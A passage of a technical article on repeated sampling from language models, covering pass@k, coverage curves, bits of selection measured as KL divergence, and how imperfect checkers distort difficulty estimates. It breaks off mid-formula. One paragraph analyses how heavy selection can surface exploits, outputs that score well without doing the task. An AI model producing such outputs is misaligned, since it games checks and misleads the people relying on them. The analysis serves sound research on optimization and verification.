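# Repeated-sampling coverage curves as evidence of task difficulty in bits

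## Repeated sampling, coverage and bits of selection

Repeated sampling gets more out of a language model without training it further. A user gives the model the same task many times and keeps an output that passes a check. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 outputs per problem and found that the share of problems solved at least once kept rising with the number of tries. If a model solves a task once in 1,024 tries on average, picking out a success means narrowing the field to one part in 1,024, or halving it ten times. Each halving is one bit, so the task needs ten bits of selection. This figure measures how difficult the task is for that model, and a plot of tasks solved against number of tries is the obvious place to look for it.

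### Attempts, temperature and checkers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and a sampler turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. The sampling temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) explains that the sampler divides every score by T before the conversion, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 98% at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. At T = 0 the sampler always takes the top token, and every run gives the same text. At any higher temperature two runs soon produce different text, because each token drawn changes the scores of those that follow.

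The base distribution is the distribution of outputs that a model gives for a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings, before anyone selects among them. An attempt, or sample, is one independent output drawn from this distribution. An attempt can be long. When Brown and colleagues had a model fix bugs in real software, each attempt was a whole exchange between the model and its editing tools. The success rate p is the probability that a single attempt is correct.

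The sampling settings belong in that definition because they can change which tasks look solvable. Wu and colleagues drew 1,024 attempts per question at each of twelve temperatures from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the competition mathematics problems of AIME 2025. One problem asks how many zeros sin(7π sin 5x) has between 0 and 2π. At T = 0.7 two attempts succeeded, which puts the task at about nine bits, and at T = 0.9 none did. The counts alone are weak evidence that temperature mattered, because even if the success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a batch of 1,024 would contain no successes about one time in seven. The text of the attempts is stronger evidence. The two successes reduced the equation to sin 5x = k/7 and counted solutions, whereas no attempt at T = 0.9 did this, and typical ones guessed from a list of approximate crossing points. Wu and colleagues also tested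 whether more attempts at a single temperature would help. Raising the count to 13,312 solved no further problems, once GPT-5, acting as judge, had rejected right answers with invalid reasoning. Spreading attempts over the temperatures raised the share solved by 6.67 percentage points, or two problems in thirty.

That judge was there to back up a checker, or verifier, which is whatever accepts or rejects an attempt. For proofs in the formal language Lean, it is a program that verifies each step. For code, it is usually a suite of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. For a word problem with a numerical answer, it may be a comparison with the known answer, which works for measuring a model but doesn't help someone who doesn't have the answer yet. Tests can miss a bug and a right number can be a lucky guess, but for now it is simplest to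 assume a checker that accepts all correct attempts and no others.

### Coverage and pass@k

Coverage is the expected share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It is usually called pass@k when a program checks the attempts. The metric goes back to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which describes a system that translated pseudocode into programs and used test cases to check whether they worked. With up to 100 compilations per program, search raised the success rate from 25.6% for the top-ranked translation alone to 44.7%.

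*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave pass@k its present form. The paper introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred attempts per problem. Although Codex is long obsolete, *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026), a study of sampling from a newer kind of language model, still describes pass@k as the standard measure of whether any of k samples solves a problem.

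A user can still end up with a wrong answer when pass@k is high. Chen and colleagues note that the metric is equivalent to letting an oracle who knows the tests pick the best of k attempts. With Codex-S, a further-trained version of Codex, at least one of 100 attempts passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. Picking the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token under the model solved only 44.5%.

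The direct way to estimate pass@k is to draw k attempts per task and see whether any succeeds, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number N, count the c correct ones, and compute for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. The figure for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

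If c = 2 of N = 10 attempts are correct and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 groups of three attempts, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120 ≈ 0.533.

A more natural-looking formula puts the observed success rate into the probability of at least one success, giving 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.488. This is correct if the true rate is exactly 0.2, but c varies from one batch of ten to the next. Averaged over all the batches that a true rate of 0.2 can produce, the natural formula gives 0.451, which is too low, while Chen and colleagues' formula gives 0.488. Their formula gives the correct average because any k of the N independent attempts are themselves k independent attempts. The chance that they all fail is therefore (1 − p)^k, and averaging over every such group preserves that expectation. The estimator cannot go beyond k = N, and if c is zero it returns zero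 for every k, however close the model may have come to a first success.

A coverage curve plots coverage against k, usually with k on a logarithmic axis. For a single task with success rate p, the curve is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's curve is the average of its tasks' curves, and Brown and colleagues found that it often rises in nearly a straight line over several orders of magnitude of k.

Temperature makes these plots harder to interpret. *CarBoN* (2025) observes that at low temperature many samples are nearly identical, which wastes the extra budget. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Some plots therefore use the best temperature for each k. This is a sensible way to report what a model can do, but the resulting curve mixes several base distributions, so it doesn't correspond to a single success rate per task.

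Brown and colleagues also note that with unlimited attempts, any model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability will solve every problem. Only the number of attempts it takes is therefore informative.

### Optimization measured in bits

Counting selection in bits predates sampling from language models. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a way to quantify the power of any process that steers toward some outcomes over others, such as a human designer or natural selection. He divided the size of the whole space of states by the total size of the states at least as good as the one achieved, then took the base-two logarithm. A process with 20 bits of power can hit a target that is about one in a million (2^20 is 1,048,576). Six weeks later, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, he described the same quantity as the improbability of doing at least as well without optimization,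 relative to some prior measure of what would happen in that case.

Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, explains that each bit halves the remaining probability, so an outcome at the 50th percentile has one bit and an outcome at the 75th has two. Reaching the best of eight equally likely states takes three bits.

The measure drew objections early on. A commenter under *Optimization* complained that the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search if one ignores the number of evaluations, the time and the resources. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) asked what a million random tries was supposed to mean. Repeated sampling answers both objections, because the number of draws is on the horizontal axis of the coverage curve and a random try is one draw from the base distribution.

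The number of bits still depends on the starting measure. Yudkowsky remarked that a solution that looks obvious to a person, and so counts for little on the person's scale, may be very hard for a chimpanzee to find. Altair likewise treats the choice of prior as a choice of what to measure against. In repeated sampling, a proof that requires ten bits of selection from one model may require less than one bit from a better model, so a count of bits always describes a task and a base distribution together.

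### Divergence from the base distribution

Machine learning reached a similar measure through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It compares two probability distributions over the same outputs. Let P be the base distribution and Q the distribution of outputs after selection. For each output, take the factor by which selection has multiplied its probability, take the logarithm of that factor, and average the result over the outputs that selection actually returns:

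D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log2( Q(x) / P(x) ).

The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. Base-two logarithms give the divergence in bits. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Hilton and Gao (2022), in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, use this divergence to measure how much optimization has taken place. They give the case that matters most here, in which one keeps drawing samples and returns the first that falls in some set S. Outputs outside S drop to probability zero, and those inside keep their relative proportions, so each of them becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/P(S), where P(S) is the probability that a single sample falls in S. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the returned outputs, and since the factor is the same for all of them, it equals −log2 P(S). For example, if two of eight equally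 likely outputs are correct, returning the first correct sample raises the probability of each correct output from 1/8 to 1/2, a factor of four, so the divergence is two bits.

If S is the set of correct answers, P(S) is the success rate p, and −log2 p is the number of bits the task needs. At p = 1/1,024, selection multiplies the probability of each correct output by 1,024, so the divergence is exactly ten bits. Sampling until the first success takes 1,024 attempts on average, but a fixed batch of 1,024 attempts has only a 63% chance of including a success. Raising that chance to 95% takes 3,067 attempts.

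One success in 1,024 attempts also does not show that p is 1/1,024. The standard exact 95% confidence interval for that count runs from about 7.5 to 15.3 bits.

Chen and colleagues give Codex's single-attempt pass rates on three example problems. The table adds the 1-in-1,024 case, and its bits and coverage figures are calculated from the rates.

| Task | Success rate | Bits needed | Coverage, k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
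|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each element of a list | 0.9 | 0.15 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Sum the odd elements in even positions | 0.17 | 2.6 | 0.84 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Decode a string with cycled groups of letters | 0.005 | 7.6 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Hypothetical task | 1/1,024 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.62 |

Researchers use KL divergence in this work partly out of habit. In the online discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimizing too hard against a trained score, one author replied that the team had mostly used KL because earlier work did. Hilton and Gao also caution that "not all nats are equal". Picking the best of n samples achieves more with a small divergence than reinforcement learning does, so two procedures that use the same number of bits can produce different results.

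### Why the number is wanted

Hilton and Gao were writing about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers often optimize a stand-in for what they want, such as a model's prediction of human approval, and past some point more optimization makes the real result worse. In the settings they had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats (14.4 bits) before this happened. Reaching 10 nats by picking the best of many samples would require around 60,000 samples.

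One response is to cap how hard a system may select. This is easy with repeated sampling, because n attempts permit at most log2 n bits of selection. The cap has to allow the selection that the task needs, or it will exclude correct answers along with bad ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that whether such selection finds a rare exploit, an output that scores well without doing the task, depends on the exploit's probability under the base distribution and on the number of draws. The same is true of a rare correct answer. If correct answers have probability 2^-10 (ten bits) and exploits 2^-20 (twenty bits), 4,714 attempts will include a correct answer 99% of the time and an exploit less than 0.5% of the time. If those probabilities are swapped, any number of attempts large enough to find a correct answer will almost certainly produce an exploit too.

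Doing this for a real task requires estimating the bits needed, but we first have to answer two questions. How much can we infer about that number from a coverage curve, which averages over tasks of very different difficulty and stops at a finite number of attempts? And if the checker accepts some wrong answers or rejects some right ones, how many bits of selection does it actually provide, and what does it select for?

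## Theory for a single task: bits needed, bits spent and checker errors

With an exact checker, as assumed so far, returning the first accepted attempt produces a divergence of −log2 p bits. No procedure can reach a correct answer with a smaller divergence, which justifies calling −log2 p the difficulty of the task.

### The least selection that solves a task

Call the set of correct outputs S, so that P(S) = p, and take any procedure that always returns a member of S. It may search, train the model further or ask a person to choose. Let Q be the distribution of the outputs it returns, and let R be the base distribution restricted to correct outputs and rescaled to a total of one, so that P(x) = p · R(x) for every correct output x. The factor Q(x)/P(x) is then Q(x)/R(x) times 1/p. Averaging its logarithm over the returned outputs gives

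D(Q‖P) = log2(1/p) + D(Q‖R).

A divergence is never negative, so the total is at least log2(1/p), or −log2 p. The procedure reaches this minimum only if Q = R, meaning it returns correct outputs in the same proportions as the model produces them. Any bits above the minimum are spent on preferring some correct outputs to others. If two of eight equally likely outputs are correct, a procedure that always returns the same one of the two spends three bits on a task that needs two. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper on storing scanned text in databases, proves the minimum in an appendix and uses it to justify keeping the original relative probabilities of the strings that a system retains.

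Many procedures succeed only some of the time. Suppose one returns a correct output with probability c, where c is greater than p. The chain rule for divergence, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) sets out among its textbook preliminaries, splits the divergence of a random choice made in stages into one part per stage. Here the stages are whether the output is correct and which output it is:

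D(Q‖P) = d(c‖p) + c · D(correct) + (1 − c) · D(incorrect),

where D(correct) and D(incorrect) are the divergences within each group of outputs, and

d(c‖p) = c · log2(c/p) + (1 − c) · log2((1 − c)/(1 − p)).

This last quantity is the binary divergence d(c‖p), the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities c and p. The divergences within the groups cannot be negative, so a success probability of c requires at least d(c‖p) bits. The result is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which discarding detail never increases a divergence. *Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) bounds a learner's chance of success in the same way, by reducing everything the learner did to whether it succeeded.

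The binary divergence is log2(1/p) at c = 1 and zero at c = p. If p = 1/1,024, succeeding every time needs ten bits, but succeeding half the time needs only about four. In the second case, each correct output becomes 512 times as likely, which is nine bits, and each incorrect output becomes about half as likely, which is about minus one bit. Correct and incorrect outputs each occur half the time, so the divergence is the average of these two values, about four bits.

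### Bits needed, permitted and spent

A sampler that draws n attempts and returns one of them can return an output x only if x is among the draws, which happens with probability at most n · P(x). No output can therefore become more than n times as likely as in a single draw, so the divergence is at most log2 n. This ceiling, the bits permitted, holds for every rule for choosing among the attempts.

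Take a task with p = 1/1,024 and a batch of n = 1,024 attempts. The task needs ten bits and the batch permits ten bits, but the procedure spends much less. The batch contains a correct attempt with probability 63.2%, and in that case the sampler returns it. Otherwise the sampler returns one of the wrong attempts at random. Since this leaves the proportions within each group unchanged, the bits spent are exactly the binary divergence:

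0.632 × 9.34 − 0.368 × 1.44 ≈ 5.4 bits.

So a single batch with an exact checker is as economical as any procedure with a 63% success rate can be.

Papers on best-of-n usually give a different figure for the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n in nats, which is 8.6 bits for n = 1,024. The derivation assigns each attempt a percentile rank u between 0 and 1 according to its score. A single attempt's rank is uniformly distributed, while the highest of n ranks has density n · u^(n−1). The formula is the average logarithm of that density. Hilton and Gao's OpenAI post gave it for distributions without point masses, in which no single output has a positive probability. A language model's outputs do have positive probabilities, and some short answers have large ones.

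Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time, so the divergence approaches one bit. The formula gives 8.6 bits at n = 1,024, and its value grows without limit.

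Their proof assumes that no two outputs have the same score, but under a pass/fail checker almost every output ties with others. Responding to an earlier version of their paper, Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, extended the bound to scores with ties. The extension requires that outputs with the same score keep the same proportions relative to one another after selection, which holds for pass/fail checking if the sampler breaks ties at random. In terms of percentile ranks, Mroueh's argument is that selection affects the returned output only through the winning rank. Passing from ranks to outputs discards detail, so the divergence between the output distributions before and after selection cannot exceed the divergence between the corresponding rank distributions.

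The chain rule splits the missing 3.2 bits in the example into two parts. A fine-grained score would rank every correct output above every wrong one and also rank the outputs within each group. In batches with at least one success, picking the highest-ranked correct attempt adds only about 0.06 bits, because there are rarely more than one or two to choose from. In the 37% of batches without a success, picking the highest-ranked of 1,024 wrong attempts takes 8.6 bits, which adds 3.1 bits to the average. A pass/fail checker doesn't rank wrong attempts, so it doesn't use those 3.1 bits.

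The table shows the same task with batches of different sizes.

| Attempts n | Chance of success | Bits spent | Usual formula | Bits permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 0.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| 1,024 | 63% | 5.4 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| 3,067 | 95% | 9.2 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| 10,240 | over 99.99% | 10.0 | 11.9 | 13.3 |

Bits spent level off at the ten bits needed, because once a batch is almost certain to contain a success, further attempts add almost nothing. The formula keeps rising, and for large n it exceeds the bits spent by about log2(np) − 1.44 bits. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is accurate when the sampler is unlikely to draw the returned output more than once, as when the outputs are long texts and no two get the same score. For short answers, it can be inaccurate even at small n. When they asked Gemma 9B, a small Google model, for the capital of France, the formula was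 well above the true divergence at around 20 samples. The formula never understates the bits spent, so it is still a safe upper bound, but it can greatly overstate how much selection a pass/fail checker performed.

Sampling until the first accepted attempt avoids these complications, because the divergence then depends only on the acceptance rate. Beirami and colleagues show how to estimate this divergence from a single run. If the sampler accepts attempt number M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate in nats. Acceptance on the fourth attempt gives 1.83 nats, or 2.6 bits, and acceptance on the 1,024th gives 10.8 bits. The simpler estimate, log2 M, is on average about 0.8 bits too low when acceptances are rare. For a rare success, the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate from one run is about 1.9 bits, so a task that needs ten bits could easily appear to need eight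 or twelve.

### Why bits do not fix the number of attempts

The average number of attempts is 1/p only if every attempt is a whole answer and is checked only at the end. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. A whole attempt is correct with probability 1/1,024, so a sampler that checks whole attempts needs 1,024 of them on average, or 10,240 steps. If the checker can check each step as soon as the model writes it, the sampler can redraw a bad step immediately. Each step then takes two draws on average, so the whole answer takes about 20 draws.

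Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. For a single correct string of D binary symbols and a model that picks each symbol at random, finding the string takes D · 2^D calls to the model on average if the verifier checks only whole strings, and 2D if it checks after each symbol.

Both methods always return the same string, so both produce a divergence of D bits. By the chain rule, the stepwise method spends one bit at each step. It needs fewer draws because ten one-bit searches take about two draws each, while a single ten-bit search takes about a thousand. The number of attempts therefore measures the bits needed only when the sampler checks whole attempts. If a person or an agent solves a task in a few tries because they can see where they went wrong, the task may still need many bits.

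The saving depends on a demanding kind of checker, which Botta and colleagues define as one that accepts a partial answer exactly when some continuation would make it correct. Even when this checker is perfect, stepwise acceptance can distort the distribution of answers. Suppose a model writes three random binary symbols and every string except 111 is correct. Checking whole strings makes the seven correct strings equally likely and spends 0.19 bits. Checking stepwise changes nothing until the model has written 11, and then forces a 0. The string 110 then has probability 1/4 and the other correct strings have 1/8 each, which spends 0.25 bits.

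A small change to the setup makes the distortion serious. Suppose a model chooses between two approaches with equal probability, then finishes correctly with probability 1/2 after one and 1/1,024 after the other. The task needs only 2.0 bits, and sampling whole attempts takes about four attempts, or eight steps, on average. A stepwise checker accepts both approaches because either can lead to a correct answer, so half the time the sampler is stuck with the one that almost never works. Averaged over both approaches, it spends 5.5 bits and takes 514 steps. A sampler that can go back avoids this problem. Botta and colleagues let theirs erase the last few tokens after a rejection, which improved efficiency, accuracy and diversity in experiments that included writing test cases for Python functions.

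Information from outside the search also reduces the number of attempts. Yueksel considers an unknown k-bit answer, with all values equally likely, and a learner who can test one candidate at a time with an exact checker. The learner needs up to 2^k − 1 checks to be certain of success, or 1,023 for a ten-bit answer. Working through a list of the candidates takes about 512 checks on average, half as many as random sampling, because a list has no repeats. A well-chosen one-bit hint halves the number of candidates, so after three such hints 127 checks are enough. More generally, succeeding with probability s within n checks requires at least d(s ‖ (n + 1)/2^k) bits of hints, where d is again the binary divergence and (n + 1)/2^k, which replaces p, is the learner's chance of success without hints.

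### Bits spent when the checker errs

Now let the checker make mistakes. It accepts a correct attempt with probability t, the true positive rate, and an incorrect attempt with probability f, the false positive rate. (A later section covers the rates that researchers have measured for test suites.) The sampler draws attempts until the checker accepts one. The probability that the checker accepts a given attempt is

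s = tp + f(1 − p),

and the precision, the share of accepted attempts that are truly correct, is tp/s.

Suppose also that the checker always gives the same verdict on the same output, as a deterministic test suite does. The accepted outputs then form a fixed set with probability s under the base distribution, and returning the first accepted attempt has a divergence of −log2 s. Since s equals tp divided by the precision, taking logarithms gives

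bits spent = bits needed + log2(1/t) − log2(1/precision).

The term log2(1/t) is the part of the selection that comes from the checker rejecting correct answers. The term log2(1/precision) is the further selection that would be needed to pick the correct answers out of the accepted ones.

The table applies this to a task with p = 1/1,024, which needs ten bits.

| True positive rate t | False positive rate f | Average draws until acceptance | Bits spent | Precision |
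|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 1/10,000 | 929 | 9.9 | 91% |
| 1 | 1/1,000 | 506 | 9.0 | 49% |
| 1 | 1/100 | 91 | 6.5 | 8.9% |
| 1 | 1/10 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.0% |
| 1/2 | 0 | 2,048 | 11 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 1/100 | 95 | 6.6 | 4.7% |

With a checker that accepts every correct attempt and one wrong attempt in a hundred, the search stops after about 91 draws. It spends 6.5 bits, 3.5 fewer than the task needs, and the accepted answer is wrong more than nine times out of ten. With a checker that never accepts a wrong attempt but rejects half of the correct ones, the search takes twice as many draws as it would with a perfect checker, so it spends 11 bits, one more than the task needs.

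Anyone who estimates difficulty from the checker's verdicts is therefore measuring s instead of p. A lax checker makes a task look easier than it is, and a strict one makes it look harder. More sampling does not reveal the error, because with the lax checker in the example, the chance of at least one acceptance in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k, which is exactly the coverage curve of a 6.5-bit task with an exact checker. The two kinds of mistake can also cancel. If the checker rejects half of the correct attempts and accepts about one wrong attempt in 2,000, then s is almost exactly 1/1,024, and the estimate is the correct ten bits even though about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

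If the checker's verdict on the same output can vary, as it can when another language model acts as judge, the identity becomes an upper bound, and the divergence is less than −log2 s. Suppose the judge rejects every wrong attempt and accepts each correct one with probability 1/2. The search takes 2,048 draws on average, as with the strict test suite. But every correct answer is equally likely to be accepted, so the returned answers have the same distribution as under an exact checker, and the divergence is 10 bits, not 11.

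With a fixed number of attempts, the user sometimes gets nothing. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability that a sampler returns a correct answer if it draws N attempts and picks at random among those the checker accepts:

precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

This is the chance that the checker accepts anything, multiplied by the chance that what it accepts is correct. For small N it is close to the success rate with an exact checker. At N = 10 the lax checker gives a correct answer 0.93% of the time, and an exact one 0.97%. At N = 100 the figures are 5.9% and 9.3%, and at N = 1,000 they are 8.9% and 62%. Iyengar proves that false positives lower the success probability by at most N · f, so they do little harm in short searches, and a test with few attempts can make a lax checker look as good as an exact one.

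The limit for large N is the precision. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses the same limit to define how much a checker can improve a model's answers with unlimited resampling. In the example, the share of correct answers rises from about 0.1% to 8.9%. This 91-fold improvement corresponds to the 6.5 bits spent, but most of the answers are still wrong.

### How rare false positives have to be

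Bayes' rule in odds form shows how good a checker must be. The odds that an attempt is correct, before anyone checks it, are p to 1 − p. An acceptance multiplies them by t/f:

odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × t/f.

Half of the accepted attempts are correct when these odds equal one, which requires f = t · p/(1 − p). When p is small, f is about t · p, the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted.

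For the ten-bit task and t = 1, this means a false positive rate of about one in a thousand. With a rate of one in a hundred, acceptance multiplies the odds by 100, from 1 in 1,023 to about 1 in 10. A precision of 99% requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 101,000. For a task that needs 20 bits, even odds require a rate of about one in a million. A test suite that works well on easy problems can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones.

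Drawing more attempts does not improve the precision. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models on their own checked solutions to mathematics problems, gives a formula for the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. This share depends on the model's ability and the checker's defect rate, but not on the number of samples. However, more sampling makes a very hard problem more likely to yield at least one accepted solution and so enter the training data. Accepted solutions to such problems are the most likely to be wrong.

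Checking an accepted attempt again can help if the mistakes are independent. In the example, a second independent acceptance multiplies the odds by another factor of 100, which raises the precision from 8.9% to 91%. A test suite with a missing test accepts the same wrong attempts every time, so running it twice doesn't help. Language-model judges fall in between. Iyengar models each attempt as having its own probability of being accepted by the judge, and shows that taking a majority vote over several verdicts can even lower the precision in a long search. This happens if voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Suppose that each verdict accepts a correct attempt with probability 0.9, that 2% of wrong attempts are plausible enough for the judge to accept them with probability 0.7, and that the judge always rejects the rest. A majority over very many verdicts accepts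 all the correct attempts and all the plausible wrong ones, so precision on the ten-bit task falls from 5.9% to 4.7%.

Checking each step instead of the whole answer changes these requirements. In the ten-step example with even chances, suppose the checker accepts every right step and a tenth of wrong ones, and a wrong step always ruins the answer but leaves the later odds unchanged. Each accepted step is then right with probability 1/1.1, or 91%, and all ten are right 39% of the time. A whole-answer checker with the same error rates would have a precision of 1%. The stepwise checker can tolerate many more false positives because right and wrong steps are equally likely before each check. This tolerance shrinks as answers get longer, and over a hundred steps the chance that all are right falls below one in ten thousand. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) addresses the same problem,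 in which small errors in a learned step checker grow during generation, and shows that a sampling method with backtracking can reduce the effect.

### Bounds on selection by a noisy signal

If t, f and p are known, the formulas above give the precision exactly. Several recent results bound what selection can achieve given only a broader description of the checker, such as how much information its verdicts carry or how its scores are distributed.

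Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, studies a cheap, noisy screen that decides which of many records deserve a careful check. Let J be the mutual information between the signal and the truth, the average number of bits by which seeing the signal reduces uncertainty about whether a record is good. If the screen selects a share α of the records, the precision among the selected ones cannot exceed

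p + √(J · ln 2 / (2α)).

For the lax checker above, J is about 0.0064 bits per attempt and α is 0.011. The upper bound on precision is 45%, while the true precision is 8.9%. Most of this gap comes from the square root in the bound, which follows from Pinsker's inequality. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) gives the inequality as 2(u − v)² ≤ d(u‖v) in nats. It is weak when one of the two probabilities is tiny, so keeping the binary divergence gives a much tighter bound for rare successes. That bound is d(precision‖p) ≤ J/α, which limits this checker's precision to 10.8%.

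Yueksel bounds the information a noisy checker can provide by its capacity, the most that one verdict can carry. A checker that gives the wrong verdict 1% of the time, in either direction, has a capacity of 0.92 bits. Identifying a ten-bit answer with 99% reliability therefore takes at least 11 checks. This minimum is correct but of little use, since even an exact checker can take up to 1,023 checks to be certain. Most verdicts reject a single candidate and carry far less information than the capacity. Yueksel also notes that an acceptance from an exact checker is more useful than its one bit of information suggests, because the accepted answer is the solution.

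Mroueh shows that if a score's distribution under the base model has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a divergence of D nats can raise the average score by at most σ√(2D). Ten bits can therefore raise it by at most 3.7σ, and doubling that limit would take forty bits. The tails also matter in Lei You's model, where the benefit of screening more records to fill the same number of careful checks grows slowly if the scores are normally distributed, but follows a power law if they have a heavy upper tail. A higher score does not guarantee a better answer, and errors in the score reduce the gain in true quality.

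Setting a threshold turns a score into a pass/fail checker, and each threshold gives its own t and f. The curve of t against f over all thresholds is the score's ROC curve. Dorner et al. (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, prove that this curve determines the accuracy on a single task, both for best-of-n and for sampling until an attempt passes a threshold. The two methods reach the same accuracy with unlimited attempts, but sampling until an attempt passes is more accurate for a given amount of computation. They also prove that results with few attempts do not, in general, predict results with many.

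In the ten-bit task, for example, suppose two scores each accept all correct attempts and 1% of wrong ones at a lenient threshold, so both have a precision of 8.9%. At a stricter threshold, the first accepts half of the correct attempts and one in 100,000 wrong ones, which gives a precision of 98%, while the second accepts a tenth of the correct attempts and 0.5% of wrong ones, which gives a precision of 1.9%. Even at the lenient threshold, a few hundred attempts would include only a handful of acceptances, almost none of them correct, so they would provide very little evidence about which score is which.

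## Theory for a set of tasks: what the shape of a coverage curve means

The formulas so far describe a single task, but a benchmark contains many tasks of different difficulty. We again assume that the checker is exact, to separate the effect of varying difficulty from that of checker errors. If the checker errs, the acceptance rate s replaces the success rate p, as it did for a single task.

### Coverage as a blurred distribution of bits

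For independent attempts, a benchmark's coverage is the average of its tasks' individual curves:

coverage(k) = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − p)^k].

Now write B = −log2 p for the bits that a task needs and m = log2 k for the number of doublings from one attempt to k. When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to exp(−kp), and kp is 2^(m − B). The chance of solving the task in k attempts is therefore about

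1 − exp(−2^(m − B)),

which depends only on the difference between m and B. It is 63% when m = B, 98% after two more doublings and 22% with two doublings fewer. On a logarithmic axis, then, every task has the same S-shaped curve, and the bits needed determine only where along the axis the rise occurs.

At 1,024 attempts, a model almost always solves a task that needs eight bits or fewer, but solves a 14-bit task only 6% of the time. Coverage at k is thus roughly the share of tasks that need fewer than log2 k bits, so the coverage curve is a blurred copy of the cumulative distribution of difficulty. The curve's slope at k, in percentage points per doubling of attempts, is roughly the percentage of tasks per bit of difficulty around log2 k bits.

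The base-two logarithm of the number of the attempt that first solves a task equals B plus a random error, and coverage at k is the probability that this sum is at most log2 k. The blur comes from this error, which for hard tasks has a mean of −0.83 bits and a standard deviation of 1.85 bits, as it did for estimates from a single run. If every task in a benchmark needed exactly ten bits, coverage would still rise gradually, from 10% at about 108 attempts to 90% at about 2,360. If half the tasks needed nine bits and half needed eleven, the curve would differ from that one by at most 6.5 percentage points. A coverage curve can therefore reveal broad features of the distribution but not details a bit or two wide.

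The blur also limits how steep a curve can be. If a task has probability q of remaining unsolved after k attempts, it has probability q² of remaining unsolved after 2k, so doubling the attempts adds q − q² to its chance of success, which is at most 1/4. A benchmark therefore cannot gain more than 25 percentage points of coverage from one doubling, however similar its tasks are.

### Tasks that range evenly over twenty bits

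Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's tasks need between zero and one bit, 5% need between one and two, and so on up to 20 bits, with an even spread within each interval. The density of tasks at success rate p is then 1/(20 · ln 2 · p). To find the coverage, multiply this by 1 − (1 − p)^k and integrate over p. The quotient [1 − (1 − p)^k]/p equals 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(k−1), and integrating these terms from zero to one gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/k. As long as k is well below 2^20, we can ignore the missing tasks beyond 20 bits, and

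coverage(k) ≈ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (20 · ln 2).

The sum in brackets grows like the natural logarithm of k, so each doubling of k adds about ln 2 to the sum and about five percentage points (1/20) to coverage. Plotted against k on a logarithmic axis, coverage is a straight line. It is 7.2% at one attempt, 24.4% at 16 and 54.2% at 1,024.

Half of these tasks need fewer than ten bits, so an unblurred curve would stand at 50% after 1,024 attempts. The actual curve is four points higher because the model solves more tasks above ten bits than it misses below ten bits. This difference corresponds to the 0.83-bit shift described above. The line also bends at both ends. The first doubling adds only 3.6 points because no task needs less than zero bits, and from about 2^17 attempts onwards the gains shrink because fewer harder tasks remain.

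Over the range where one of Brown and colleagues' curves is nearly straight, the benchmark therefore has about the same number of tasks at each level of difficulty, measured in bits for the model being sampled. The slope gives that number.

### How exponential decay on each task becomes a power law

For a single task, the chance of having no success falls exponentially, because each additional attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. Brown and colleagues nevertheless fitted their benchmark curves with the formula

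coverage(k) ≈ exp(−a · k^(−b)),

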